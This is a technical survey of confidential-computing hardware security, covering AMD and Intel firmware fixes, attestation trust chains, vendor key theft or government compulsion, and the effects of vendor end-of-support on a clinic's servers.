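AMD fixed Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in the same round of firmware. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, gives exact dates for the BreakFAST fixes. AMD released the first 61 days after the flaw was reported and the last server fix 80 days after. That is a good response time for a flaw in something as basic as memory routing. AMD's embedded processors, which are used in network and industrial equipment, got fixes later. The newest series got the BreakFAST and Staleus fixes on 13 April 2026.

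The three attacks became public four to six and a half months after AMD released the server fixes. Operators could use that time to update, but customers did not yet know to insist on the new firmware.

Mior became public before AMD had finished releasing fixes. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD had released new SEV firmware in August but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, a month after the disclosure. Fixes for embedded chips will come later. The researchers switched on debug mode in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor. They did not test Zen 3 or Zen 4 but consider them potentially affected.

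Giersfeld and colleagues argue that AMD needs to deal with the underlying design. The secure processor uses its full privileges even for requests that do not need them, the hypervisor can make a device's addresses overlap with memory, and the network then sends the secure processor's data to the device. Correcting one routing setting at a time leaves these problems in place. Mior, which is unrelated to the Fabricked fix, supports the argument, as does RMPocalypse, an October 2025 attack in which two members of the same group corrupted the ownership table in yet another way.

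Intel has used this record in its own favour. Bryant, who runs Intel's incident response, counts ten hardware vulnerabilities that outsiders found in AMD's newest platforms since early 2023, and only one in Intel's that required a change to an existing defence. The comparison is less telling than it looks, because a low count can mean either a better design or one that few outsiders can examine. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde say in *FABRICKED* that they gave up analysing Intel's equivalent checks because Intel keeps them proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published some of its firmware code, which gave them somewhere to start. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that the more than 200 vulnerabilities the two companies disclosed in November 2026 included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and that some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable.

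### How a fix reaches the clinic's server

After AMD releases a fix, each motherboard or server maker still has to build it into its own BIOS. AMD signs the secure processor's firmware and sends it to these makers in a package that also contains start-up code for the rest of the machine. Some makers, such as MiTAC Computing in its *Security Center*, list which BIOS version for each product contains the fixes from a particular AMD bulletin.

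An update may pass through another company between the motherboard's maker and the customer. Thomas-Krenn sells servers built on other companies' motherboards, and it tests their BIOS updates before offering them to its customers. Its *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes this process for an AMD bulletin of October 2025. Customers who don't want to wait can get the update from the motherboard's maker, but without Thomas-Krenn's assurance that it runs well on their system.

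The operator then has to move or stop the virtual machines on the server, install the BIOS and restart. Shen and Qin note that AMD also lets operators load new SEV firmware and microcode while a server is running. This can save weeks if the fix needs nothing else. Mior's August firmware may be useful in this way, though AMD tells customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker.

SEV-SNP treats everyone in this chain except AMD as untrusted. The signature stops them from altering the secure processor's firmware, but nothing forces them to deliver it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the Fabricked fix. A clinic worried about its provider needs better evidence than the provider's answer and has to look for it in the attestation report.

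For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum SEV firmware versions the clinic needs to see in the attestation report: 29 on Milan, 28 on Genoa and 5 on Turin, AMD's Zen 5 generation. For BreakFAST, AMD (2026) published similar values, then removed them on 24 September without giving a reason. The Staleus bulletin lists no such values.

AMD shipped all three fixes in the same packages, so the clinic can reasonably treat the version number for the Fabricked fix as a minimum for the other two. But AMD has not confirmed that a server with that version number has all three fixes. If part of the BreakFAST fix is in the platform's start-up code, an operator might be able to reach the required number by loading only the new SEV firmware, without the rest of the fix.

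AMD says in the same bulletin that one of the two BreakFAST flaws could let an attacker run code on the secure processor in the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations. On Milan, running such code made it possible to extract the root seed. Nobody has shown that the fuses in the newer chips can be attacked in the same way, but if they can, an operator could return to firmware from before December 2025, and the later version numbers would prove nothing on those chips either.

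### Signature algorithms that chips cannot change

Flaws such as EntrySign come from using cryptography badly. A mathematical advance against a signature algorithm could do similar damage even if the vendor had made no mistakes. The consequences would depend on whether the algorithm runs in the chip's permanent circuits or in its replaceable software.

| What the signature protects | Algorithm | Where the check or signing happens | Can the vendor change it on existing chips? |
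|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Milan's boot loader | RSA-PSS | Boot ROM | No |
| AMD microcode | RSA, with an AES-CMAC fingerprint of the key | Processor ROM | No, though updates can add further checks |
| AMD attestation reports | ECDSA | SEV firmware | Probably |
| Intel quotes | ECDSA | Intel's signing enclaves | Probably |

Milan's boot ROM contains the RSA check and a fingerprint of AMD's public key. Anyone who learned to forge RSA signatures could sign their own boot loader, and every Milan chip would run it. They could give it the highest version number, 255, and the boot ROM would pass it the root seed. AMD could not fix this on chips it had already sold.

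ECDSA would be easier to replace. AMD could write firmware that signs reports with a new algorithm, using a key derived from the same fused seed. Hash functions protect the seed, so a break in ECDSA would not reveal it. If AMD keeps copies of the seeds, it could certify the new keys without collecting the chips. Intel could similarly rewrite its signing enclaves. Both companies would need new certificate chains, and every verifier would have to update its software. But if RSA had also failed, an attacker could replace AMD's new firmware, and verifiers could not trust reports signed with the new algorithm.

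The best-known threat to RSA and ECDSA is a large quantum computer, which could calculate a private key from the public one. NIST, the US standards agency, published signature standards in 2024 meant to resist such a machine. One of them, ML-DSA, relies on a different kind of mathematical problem, involving lattices.

Vendors can build the new schemes into the boot code of future chips, but no update can add them to Milan's boot ROM. The clinic can ask its vendors which algorithms are fixed in the silicon and prefer chips whose boot code can accept new ones.

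## When the vendor is breached or compelled by a government

The attacks described so far start with a chip or the server around it. Someone who controls the vendor's keys or systems could get at the clinic's records without finding a flaw or fitting an interposer. That person might be a thief, a dishonest employee or an official with a court order. They could do three kinds of harm:

- read past data, meaning files the clinic has already stored or messages it has already sent
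- impersonate machines, and so collect the secrets that the clinic sends from then on
- sign hostile firmware, which makes a genuine chip run code that defeats its own protections

| What the attacker controls | Read past data | Impersonate machines | Sign hostile firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor root key | Not directly | Yes, any chip under that root | Not with Intel's; unclear with AMD's |
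| Firmware signing key | Yes, data sealed to a chip that runs the firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Device secrets the vendor kept | Not on Intel; probably on AMD | Yes, the chips concerned | No |
| Attestation servers | Not directly | Yes, if the attacker can issue certificates or approvals | No |

Someone who steals a device key cannot use it to decrypt messages recorded before the theft, because the key only signs reports.

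Impersonation can still expose old data indirectly. The clinic's encrypted records are already on the operator's disks. If the program restarts and the clinic sends its decryption key to an impostor, anyone with a copy of those disks can read every record.

### The root key

Whoever has the vendor root key can pass off a laptop as a genuine chip, with any identity and firmware version. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* places the certificate for signing version tables under the same root, so the key holder could also approve old firmware or sign a revocation list that leaves out a stolen key.

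AMD describes its root key as the root of trust for each product and ties the key's public half to every device. The chips may also use the key to check firmware, in which case someone who stole it could sign malicious firmware as well.

The clinic could catch some forgeries by requesting the chip's certificate from AMD and comparing it with the one the operator supplied. An AMD chip always computes the same device key for the same firmware versions, so if the public keys differ, one of the certificates is false. This would not help if AMD were obeying a government order, because AMD could send the clinic the same false certificate.

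Recovery would be slow because no higher authority can revoke a root certificate. Intel signed its own, and verifiers accept it only because somebody installed it. Intel would have to announce the theft, create a new root and reissue its certificates, and every verifier would have to delete the old root. AMD's root certificates last 25 years, so if AMD's key were stolen, a verifier that nobody updates could keep accepting forgeries for decades.

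### The firmware signing key

A thief with this key also needs someone to install the hostile firmware, which any operator can do. The firmware could then read the clinic's data while the program runs and put a false measurement in the attestation report. It could probably also open files that the program had sealed to that chip. This applies to Intel's chips too, because although Intel says it erased its own copy of the sealing key, the processor still has one that hostile microcode could use.

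The clinic would probably not notice a hostile build. AMD's device keys depend only on version numbers, so a hostile build with an ordinary version number would sign with the usual key. An investigator might find a file on the server that AMD had never published, but the clinic cannot inspect the server.

A court could order the vendor to sign one file and give it to one operator, without seizing the key. An employee with access to the signing system could do the same in secret. If the key were stolen, the vendor could not replace it on chips such as Milan, whose boot ROM permanently contains a fingerprint of AMD's public key.

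### Device secrets the vendor keeps

If a thief copied the vendor's records of device secrets, they could compute keys that match genuine certificates. Comparing certificates would not expose the theft, and new firmware would not lock the thief out, because they could compute the next key too. A court could order the vendor to hand over just one chip's secret, which would leave no false certificate or strange firmware for anyone to find.

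Someone who obtained these records should not be able to use them to decrypt sealed files on Intel machines. Sahira_Intel told a customer that a server with several processors sends Intel only its provisioning root keys and keeps its sealing root keys. AMD's customers are probably less protected, because someone with a chip's root seed may also be able to compute the keys that programs on the chip use to encrypt stored data.

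Owners of multi-processor Intel servers can replace their platform keys through a factory reset, a remedy that other owners lack. According to Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*, the reset makes the processors generate new random platform keys, which the operator then registers with Intel. An operator who originally let Intel store the keys can also use a reset to switch to indirect registration, under which Intel discards the keys it receives. The operator has to move any sealed data before the reset, because it replaces the sealing keys too.

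Indirect registration offers less protection against a government than its description suggests. The operator's platform manifest contains the server's provisioning root keys, encrypted so that Intel's registration service can read them, and Intel tells operators who use this method to keep a copy of the manifest. Even if Intel has deleted the keys, anyone with both the manifest and the service's private key could recover them. A thief who copied only Intel's database would not get the keys, but a government could order the operator to hand over the manifest and Intel to decrypt it.

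Revoking stolen device keys is harder for AMD than for Intel. Standard revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, but AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so the list has no ordinary way to single out one chip. The clinic would have to block the chip by its hardware identifier instead. If a thief took the records for a whole product, the clinic's only option would be to stop accepting that product.

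### The attestation servers

An intruder's power depends on which of the vendor's servers they reach. If they could use the intermediate key that issues device certificates, they could certify chips that don't exist, much as a thief with the root key could. However, the vendor could revoke the intermediate key and create another under the same root.

An intruder who could sign Intel's version tables could mark flawed firmware as up to date, but an attacker would still have to exploit the flaw. Customers could catch the false entry by comparing tables, since Intel publishes the same ones for everyone. Intel could recover fairly quickly. When its table-signing certificate expired in May 2025, it had a new one ready the same day.

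When an operator replaces a processor in a multi-processor server, Intel's registration service signs a certificate for the new one, and the existing processors then share the platform keys with it. Someone who could forge that certificate might get genuine processors to share the keys with a fake one, but they would also need physical access and a way to imitate a processor. Operators can turn the feature off.

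Someone who stole a hosted verifier's token-signing key, such as Intel Trust Authority's, could approve any machine, but only for customers who rely on that verifier. The clinic could detect this by also checking the quote locally.

### Breaches that came close

There appears to be no publicly known theft of a TEE vendor's root key. After a series of leaks in 2022 and 2023, Intel's security team (IPAS_Security) wrote in *Chips & Salsa Episode 59* that Intel keeps its production signing keys in hardware security modules and that, to its knowledge, none had been leaked. The statement does not cover later years or the keys of AMD, Nvidia and AWS.

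In 2023 criminals published data stolen from MSI, which makes laptops and motherboards. The data included private keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's start-up firmware before running it. The computer's maker signs the firmware, and the chipset's fuses hold a fingerprint of the maker's public key. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted private Boot Guard keys for 166 products and other firmware signing keys for 57. Duo's *Intel BootGuard firmware signing keys found in MSI data leak* gives 116 products for Boot Guard, the count in the first reports.

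Anyone with these keys could sign altered firmware that the affected computers would accept. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023) explains that an attacker with administrator rights could install such firmware without physical access if the leak included both the product's Boot Guard key and its key for update packages. Makers cannot change the fused fingerprint, so Binarly expected revocation to take years where it was possible at all. Binarly checked the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that the intruders had planted malicious code.

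Some of the leaked keys also protected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel's own server business. Intel said these were test or pre-production keys, and that some manufacturers had shipped example keys instead of making their own. Binarly replied that good documentation is not enough if nobody checks the finished products, and asked why Intel's servers had the same mistake. Intel may well be right that its most valuable keys were safe, but that did not help the customers who bought the affected computers.

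The mistake has since happened again at Clevo, which builds laptops that other companies sell under their own names. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) reported that Clevo had included its private Boot Guard keys in firmware updates that anyone could download. Clevo reportedly withdrew the files, but by mid-October 2025 it had not announced any remedy for computers already sold.

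A Boot Guard key cannot sign an attestation report or certify a chip, and TEEs such as SEV-SNP are designed to withstand hostile start-up firmware. But recovery is similar for Boot Guard and Milan's firmware check, because both depend on a fingerprint that nobody can rewrite.

PKfail, disclosed in 2024, involved a compromised platform key, the top key for Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the operating system. American Megatrends (AMI), which writes start-up firmware for many computer makers, had supplied test keys that the makers were supposed to replace. Many never did, even though the certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found untrusted keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it scanned. The keys affected almost 900 devices, in firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024.

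Someone, apparently an employee of a contract manufacturer, posted one of the private keys on GitHub in a file protected only by a four-character password. According to the timeline in LABScon's *PKfail* (2024), the files went up in January 2023 and AMI had the last copies on GitHub taken down that June, but by then the Internet Archive also had a copy.

Platform keys are in rewritable storage, so they are easier to replace than Boot Guard keys. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that installs a new key. Some owners had to fix the problem without their manufacturer's help. According to Intel's *PKFail* (2024), all the Intel products on Binarly's list had reached end of life and would get no updates.

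In early 2022 the extortion group LAPSUS$ stole two certificates and their signing keys from Nvidia, which now sells confidential computing hardware. Nvidia had used the certificates for Windows software. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that malware signed with them appeared one day after the leak. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows accepts expired certificates for drivers so that older hardware keeps working.

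Revoking the stolen certificates was possible but risked blocking genuine Nvidia drivers. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later described one of them as revoked. The certificates had no role in GPU attestation, so the thieves could not use them to forge a report from a confidential GPU. But the theft shows that an expiry date gives little protection if the software checking it makes exceptions, and some TEE verifiers can be configured to make them.

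In the MSI, Clevo and PKfail cases, private keys were in source code or download packages. A hardware security module would have made the keys much harder to copy, but it does not stop an authorised employee from misusing a key, and it gives no protection against a court order.

### Orders to the operator and the chip maker

*Physical integrity*, the survey by an engineer at Ritual, argues that a government could defeat a TEE by giving orders to both the cloud operator and the chip maker. For the clinic, the attack could go like this:

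1. The chip maker hands over one server's device key, or certifies a false one.
2. The operator restarts the clinic's program and directs the clinic's next attestation request to an ordinary computer.
3. That computer signs a report with the expected measurement, and the clinic sends its decryption key.
4. The operator decrypts its copy of the disks and runs the clinic's program on the ordinary computer, so the doctors notice nothing.

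The argument has several premises, and the evidence for them varies:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator controls the network and everything around the TEE | Documented |
| Governments can secretly demand customers' information from operators | Documented |
| The chip maker has secrets that can forge a machine's report | Documented for Intel servers whose keys Intel stores; a strong inference for AMD |
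| A government can force a chip maker to hand over or use those secrets | Plausible, but no public case involves a TEE vendor |
| A government has already done so | Conjecture |

The survey's author calls the third premise speculative. He is too cautious about Intel, which documents that it keeps such secrets for some servers.

The survey is less careful about the law. It relies on national security letters, which are US demands for records that normally come with a gag order, and counts over 11,000 of them in 2023. But the main statute behind these letters covers customers' names, addresses, length of service and billing records. It does not cover a chip maker's signing keys, so a government would need a warrant or court order to get them.

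Two US cases suggest that a vendor may find it harder to resist a government order if it already has a device's key than if it would have to write and sign new firmware. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, an email provider, to surrender the private keys that protected its users' connections, and its owner closed the service. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a phone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

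*Physical integrity* also describes the result as putting the encrypted data and the encryption key "in the same hands". That is true of the clinic's disks once the impostor has the clinic's key, but not of an AMD server's memory, because AMD never has the memory keys. The two orders let a government impersonate the server, but the government still has to deceive the clinic into sending something.

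The author adds that neither order would be enough alone. But an operator under a single order could fit an interposer, or use the Milan flaw to extract a server's root seed. AWS is both the vendor and the operator of its Nitro system, so a government would only have to approach one company.

Choosing a chip maker and an operator that answer to different governments helps more than using operators in several countries that each receive all the data. If every operator has all the data, one government can obtain everything from the operator within its reach. If a clinic instead rents a server from a European company with no American business, US officials might have to seek help abroad, though the major chip makers discussed here are all American.

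### Whether a TEE makes secret orders too costly

Dionna Glaze, the former Google engineer, defends TEEs as a way to make compelled disclosure too expensive. *Physical integrity* quotes her argument that cloud companies have no business reason to make staff steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business, but responds that this depends on the company and the legal system it operates in.

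Glaze's argument is convincing for ordinary requests. Without a TEE, one administrator can comply with an order by copying the memory of the clinic's virtual machine, and very few people need to know. With a TEE, the government needs a second company's help or a technical attack on the server. Either option involves more people who might object, including the second company's lawyers if its help is needed.

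The work needed to comply with a government order depends heavily on what the government asks for. Producing hostile firmware takes engineers, testing and a signature, while looking up one stored device key might take one employee a few minutes. Vendors could make secret orders much harder to carry out by deleting the device secrets they keep, but they would then need another way to certify new keys after each security fix.

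### Public logs of certificates

Websites once had a similar problem. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, issued a false certificate for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Major browsers now expect certificate companies to record the certificates they issue in public logs. The logs are append-only, so nobody can quietly remove an entry, and website owners can search them for certificates they never requested.

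AMD's specification describes no public list of chip certificates, and AMD does not store the device certificates it issues. According to an IETF wiki page, AMD's certificate service has no method for listing its contents. Intel's certificate service likewise answers requests about one platform at a time. If either company issued a false certificate to a single operator, outsiders would have no list to check for it.

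A public log of certificates would let anyone search for two that give different keys for the same chip and firmware version. The log could show a scrambled form of each chip's identifier to avoid revealing which company owns which servers. Verifiers would have to reject any certificate missing from the log, since a vendor under a secret order would otherwise leave the false certificate out.

Vendors could log firmware in the same way. If the chip itself refused any build missing from the log, a government could not have a special version signed for one server without leaving a public record. Neither log would reveal that a device key had been copied, because the thief would present the chip's genuine certificate.

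## When the vendor ends support or goes out of business

A vendor's ordinary business decisions can also leave the clinic unable to trust its server. In recent years Intel has removed SGX from its consumer chips, closed an attestation service, scheduled old versions of its certificate interface for retirement and stopped issuing security updates for many processors. People call all of these "end of life", but they break different things, and some leave much more time to react than others.

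| Event | What fails at once | What gets worse slowly | Data sealed to the old chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips lack the feature | Nothing on existing machines | Replacement hardware becomes scarce, and new drivers may drop the feature | Readable while the chip and its old software work |
| An attestation service closes | Every check that goes through the service | Machines that cannot switch services receive no new secrets | Readable on the same chip |
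| The vendor retires an interface version | Downloads by software that still uses it | Saved collateral expires, usually within 30 days | Unaffected |
| Security updates stop | Nothing | New flaws stay open | Readable, but attackers may learn to read it too |

Sealed data usually remains readable after these events because the chip computes the sealing key without contacting the vendor. If a clinic followed ANSSI's advice and kept its key with an outside service, its server cannot decrypt the records when attestation fails, even though the server still works. Keeping the key outside is still safer, because whoever controls it can decrypt the records on another machine.

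### SGX disappears from consumer chips

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors with the 11th generation of Core chips, whose desktop versions went on sale in 2021. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reported that the datasheets for the 11th- and 12th-generation desktop chips listed SGX as deprecated.

Most home users noticed the loss of SGX only if they played Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, the 4K film format. CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, said that the licence for playing these discs on a PC requires hardware protection for the video, and that SGX was the only method available. Intel confirmed that the discs cannot play on systems with 11th-generation or newer Core processors.

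Older computers could still play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies, but this was not guaranteed. CyberLink warned in *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that newer Intel drivers might also drop SGX. It advised owners to stay with 7th- to 10th-generation chips and, before updating Windows or an Intel driver, to check that the update would keep SGX working.

This put owners in an awkward position, because postponing updates leaves machines with known flaws, and researchers had already recovered PowerDVD's disc keys with the help of unpatched machines. The advice may also not have been useful for long. Tom's Hardware forum user whatever_gong82 reported in *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray* that a PowerDVD release of 25 January 2024 removed the feature.

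If a driver update stopped enclaves from running on a home computer, files sealed there would still be on the disk, but their owner would have to restore the old software to open them. The owner couldn't buy a separate device to open the files, as someone with a 4K disc can buy a separate player.

### The closure of the EPID service

On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down its EPID attestation service. Intel had checked every quote itself, so verifiers could not use saved data to check quotes after the closure.

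Customers had at least ten months' notice. In May 2024 Secret Network was already preparing to leave EPID because Intel would end it the following year. According to Intel's *End of Life Announcement*, the company limited access to the development version of the service from 29 September 2024. Developers who had missed the news therefore got a warning six months before production systems failed.

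Intel gave two reasons for the closure: many of the products that used EPID had passed the end of their servicing lifetime, and its recent products supported only DCAP. Intel's servicing dates support the first reason, since security updates ended in September 2022 for the original Skylake desktop chips and in March 2024 for their Kaby Lake successors.

Intel recommended two alternatives, DCAP and its hosted verifier, Intel Trust Authority, but many customers could only use DCAP. Trust Authority did not work with chips that supported only EPID, and according to Intel (2025), it came with no support for customers outside Microsoft's, Google's and IBM's clouds. A hospital running an SGX server on its own premises therefore had to set up DCAP.

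Whether a machine could switch to DCAP depended on its processor. DCAP needs Flexible Launch Control, a feature that lets a machine's owner, instead of Intel, decide which enclaves may start. Machines without it could not switch. Intel lists the Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 server chips as supporting both schemes, so their owners only had to change software. Secret Network later compiled a list of the consumer processors known to Intel's DCAP service, and the oldest entries are Coffee Lake and Gemini Lake chips from 2017. Skylake and most Kaby Lake machines therefore seem to have lost remote attestation permanently.

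### Old software for old sealed files

Intel then deleted the EPID functions from its SGX development kit and stopped distributing the two enclaves they relied on, according to the release notes for version 2.28. It also removed the launch enclave, which enforced Intel's list of approved software on chips without Flexible Launch Control.

The second removal matters more for stored data. On an older chip, an ordinary production enclave cannot start without the launch enclave's approval, and it must be running to unseal anything. Someone who upgraded to the new software could therefore lose access to sealed files, even though the chip and its sealing key still worked. Reinstalling the old version should restore access, but that version will get no more fixes.

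Intel expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX development kit, platform software and DCAP package by the end of 2026, but it continues to update the Linux versions.

Anyone with data sealed to such a machine should unseal it while the hardware and software still work, and re-encrypt it with a key stored elsewhere. Keeping a copy of the old installer is sensible, but it does not help if the processor fails.

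### How two networks moved to DCAP

Oasis' *Set up Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)* gave the blockchain network's operators instructions for switching from EPID to DCAP. Operators first ran a command to check whether their processor had Flexible Launch Control. Those without it had to move to newer hardware. The others shut down the node, removed the EPID packages, configured DCAP, tested it and restarted the node. Oasis asked operators of some nodes to wait for further instructions, so that it could switch them over in phases and keep the network running.

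Secret Network moved in a single upgrade, planned for 21 May 2024. The new version accepted both schemes, and operators could install and test DCAP beforehand. The chain stopped at an agreed block for about 30 minutes while operators changed versions. Secret Network told each operator to back up the node's secrets and then run a command that converted its sealed files to a newer SGX format. Operators had to do this by hand before restarting the node, so the network could not use its usual tool for automatic upgrades.

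A machine already registered with the network did not have to attest again, so its node could keep running even if DCAP failed. It would also still pass the testing tool's check because EPID worked. Secret Network strongly advised operators to fix the DCAP problem anyway. An operator who ignored this advice might have noticed nothing on 2 April 2025 and discovered the problem only when the machine next had to register.

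Both networks had people who read Intel's notices and could tell every operator what to do. A small clinic running a program written by a contractor who had since left would probably have learned of the closure only when its server stopped receiving keys.

### Retired interface versions

DCAP users also face deadlines, because Intel eventually retires old versions of the web interface that supplies collateral. In late 2022 Intel told customers that it would retire versions 2 and 3, and it later set a deadline of 31 October 2025. According to Scott_R_Intel's *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)*, the old versions had been returning a warning ever since in the HTTP headers of each response. These headers go to the program making the request, and people seldom look at them.

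Intel then extended the deadline by another six months, to 30 April 2026, about three and a half years after the first notice (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*).

If the clinic's verifier still depended on version 3 after the shutdown, its next download would fail, although saved collateral would hide the problem for up to 30 days. The same could happen if the clinic's software was current but the operator's cache was out of date.

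The fix is a software update, which is easy if somebody still maintains the program. A verifier built into an abandoned product will stop working even though the chip is sound and Intel still publishes everything the verifier needs.

### When security updates stop

Intel sets two dates for each processor family. Baseline servicing, when everyone gets security updates, ends on the first date. For some families, Intel then sells extended servicing to customers who sign a contract. All servicing ends on the second date. Intel reserves the right to change either date and to shorten or extend the baseline period.

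When the vendor ends support or goes out of business, the machine still starts, its certificate stays valid and its enclaves keep running. The owner discovers that there will be no fix only when somebody finds a new flaw.

CNX Software's *Intel Issues Product Discontinuance Schedule for Gemini Lake Processors* gives 22 January 2021 as the last order date for several of Intel's original low-cost Gemini Lake chips. Intel ended all servicing for the original line on 31 December 2024, so even the last chips it sold had about four years of updates. Baseline servicing for the newer Gemini Lake Refresh chips will end on 31 December 2026, and Intel has not yet said when all servicing will end.

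The extraction of Gemini Lake's wrapping key was announced in March 2026, 15 months after the original line lost support. The end of support was not to blame, because Intel offered no new mitigation for the chips it still serviced either. But the case shows that people keep attacking processors after the vendor stops repairing them. If an unsupported chip had a flaw that microcode could have fixed, the flaw would remain, just as a flaw in the silicon would.

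Sealed data is also at risk. A thief who copied a clinic's sealed files in 2024 and later gained access to the same machine could open them using a flaw discovered in 2028. Moving to a new server does not remove this risk if the old one is resold with its keys intact.

Baseline servicing ends on 30 June 2027 for third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, Intel's first large server chips to support only DCAP attestation. Intel's servicing table does not yet list dates for the newer generations that support TDX.

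Support can end earlier in practice, because most fixes reach a machine through its motherboard maker. Secret Network warns in its hardware guide that boards it has approved may stop working if their makers do not keep issuing security patches promptly, and that updates for several Xeon families may be infrequent. An operator could own a processor that Intel still supports but be unable to install Intel's fixes.

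### Whether attestation gives a warning

A verifier that only compares version numbers could easily fail to detect that support has ended. If Intel stops publishing fixes for a chip, the chip's last firmware remains the newest version, and the verifier could treat it as current indefinitely.

Intel has added two markers to its version tables to show when support for a chip ends. According to Intel, the first appears after baseline servicing ends and means that updates no longer go to the general market. The second appears after all servicing ends. From then on, Intel no longer assesses the chip for vulnerabilities, and a table with this marker never gives a positive status such as "UpToDate".

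Neither marker appears on the day support ends. Intel adds it at the next TCB recovery, and at first only to the newest table. Verifiers that use the default table get it 12 months later. If Intel followed this rule for the original Gemini Lake chips, the dates would be:

- 31 December 2024: all servicing ends.
- 13 May 2025: the next TCB recovery adds the marker to the newest table.
- 31 March 2026: the researcher announces that he has the wrapping key.
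- 13 May 2026: the marker reaches the default table.

A verifier using the default could therefore have kept approving these chips for more than 16 months after support ended, and for six weeks after the announcement. Unsupported chips get no fixes, so the 12-month delay only gives operators time to buy new hardware.

With the first marker, the clinic also cannot tell from the table whether this particular operator has paid for extended servicing, because the table covers a whole processor family. The clinic would have to ask, or insist on the version numbers of the latest paid update if it can find out what they are.

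Intel's public list of security fixes may not show whether a chip is vulnerable once Intel stops servicing it. Intel notes that it may not have evaluated processors past their servicing lifetime and that the list may omit them. The list includes Gemini Lake Refresh but not the original Gemini Lake chips, and a reader who doesn't know why could assume the original chips are unaffected.

AMD's attestation has no equivalent marker, so a clinic with an AMD server has to follow AMD's support announcements itself.

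### A network that made its own list

After the WireTap attack in autumn 2025, Secret Network decided to phase out Xeon E-2100 and E-2200 machines without waiting for Intel's status for them. Its *Upcoming Network Upgrades* gave operators about two months to replace the machines. Version 1.23, due in early November, would notify the affected operators, and version 1.24, due in early December, would block their machines. These chips support DCAP, so they had remained usable after EPID closed only eight months before.

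Secret Network's developers had to work out which machines to block. Each quote leads to a code for the processor family, but they learned from Intel that no complete list matches these codes to particular models. They compiled their own list from Intel's security guidance and a hobbyist website, cpu-world.com. They then blocked two server codes and every consumer code, and admitted that some details for the desktop chips might be wrong.

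Secret Network's list of discontinued chips was stricter than Intel's. It included Gemini Lake Refresh, though Intel was still issuing updates for it. "Discontinued" can mean that a chip is no longer sold, which often happens years before servicing ends. The network could be strict because its operators could rent newer servers. Secret Network's *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.24.1* later proposed the ban on listed chips to the network as part of an upgrade.

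### Insolvency, sale and break-up

So far, vendors that have ended support for a TEE have given notice and stayed in business. No major TEE vendor appears to have gone bankrupt, so there is no direct precedent for what would happen to a bankrupt vendor's keys.

Intel's finances have caused more concern than any other vendor's. It lost almost $19 billion in 2024, but far less in 2025. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10%, and SoftBank and Nvidia agreed that year to invest $2 billion and $5 billion respectively. With these backers, Intel looks unlikely to collapse suddenly, and an insolvent chip maker would probably keep trading under court protection while it reorganised. To save money, it might still close attestation services that bring in little revenue.

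A sale or break-up is easier to imagine. Intel has already sold a majority of Altera, its programmable-chip business, and passed its server-board business to MiTAC, which now supplies the boards' BIOS updates. If Intel separated its factories from its chip design, the factories would be writing secrets into another company's processors. This would not be entirely new, since AMD already relies on outside factories.

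A sale of the vendor should worry the clinic because the keys would go with the business. A buyer in another country, or a creditor with no interest in security, could gain the ability to certify false chips, and the clinic's software would show no change. The vendor's stored device secrets would be valuable to a dishonest buyer for the same reason.

The collapse of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued web certificates, is a partial comparison. When its security breach became public in late August 2011, browser makers stopped trusting its certificates within days. The Dutch government, whose own websites used them, took over the company's operations on 3 September. The government needed time to replace the certificates, and Microsoft postponed the update that blocked them in the Netherlands. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

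The websites that used DigiNotar could buy new certificates from a competitor and keep their servers. The clinic would have to replace its hardware to change vendors, because only Intel can vouch for the secrets in an Intel chip. The cases also differ because DigiNotar failed after a breach that made everyone stop trusting its root at once, whereas a chip maker that ran out of money would leave behind keys that verifiers still trusted.

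Symantec's sale of its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017 was closer to an orderly succession. Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's old certificates, so DigiCert had to issue replacements from systems that the browsers accepted. No one can set similar conditions for a chip maker's root, because each verifier decides for itself which roots to install.

### What would have to outlive the company

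If Intel or AMD closed overnight and nobody took over its services, the material the clinic had already saved would determine how long it could continue.

| What the vendor provides | What stops without it | How long saved copies last |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted verification | Approvals for customers who rely on it | Only until existing tokens expire |
| Intel's version tables and revocation lists | Strict checks of every Intel machine | About 30 days, or up to a year for the root revocation list |
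| Device certificates | Attestation by new servers, and by old ones after most firmware updates | Up to seven years |
| Root key | New intermediate certificates and root revocation lists | Existing certificates work until they expire |
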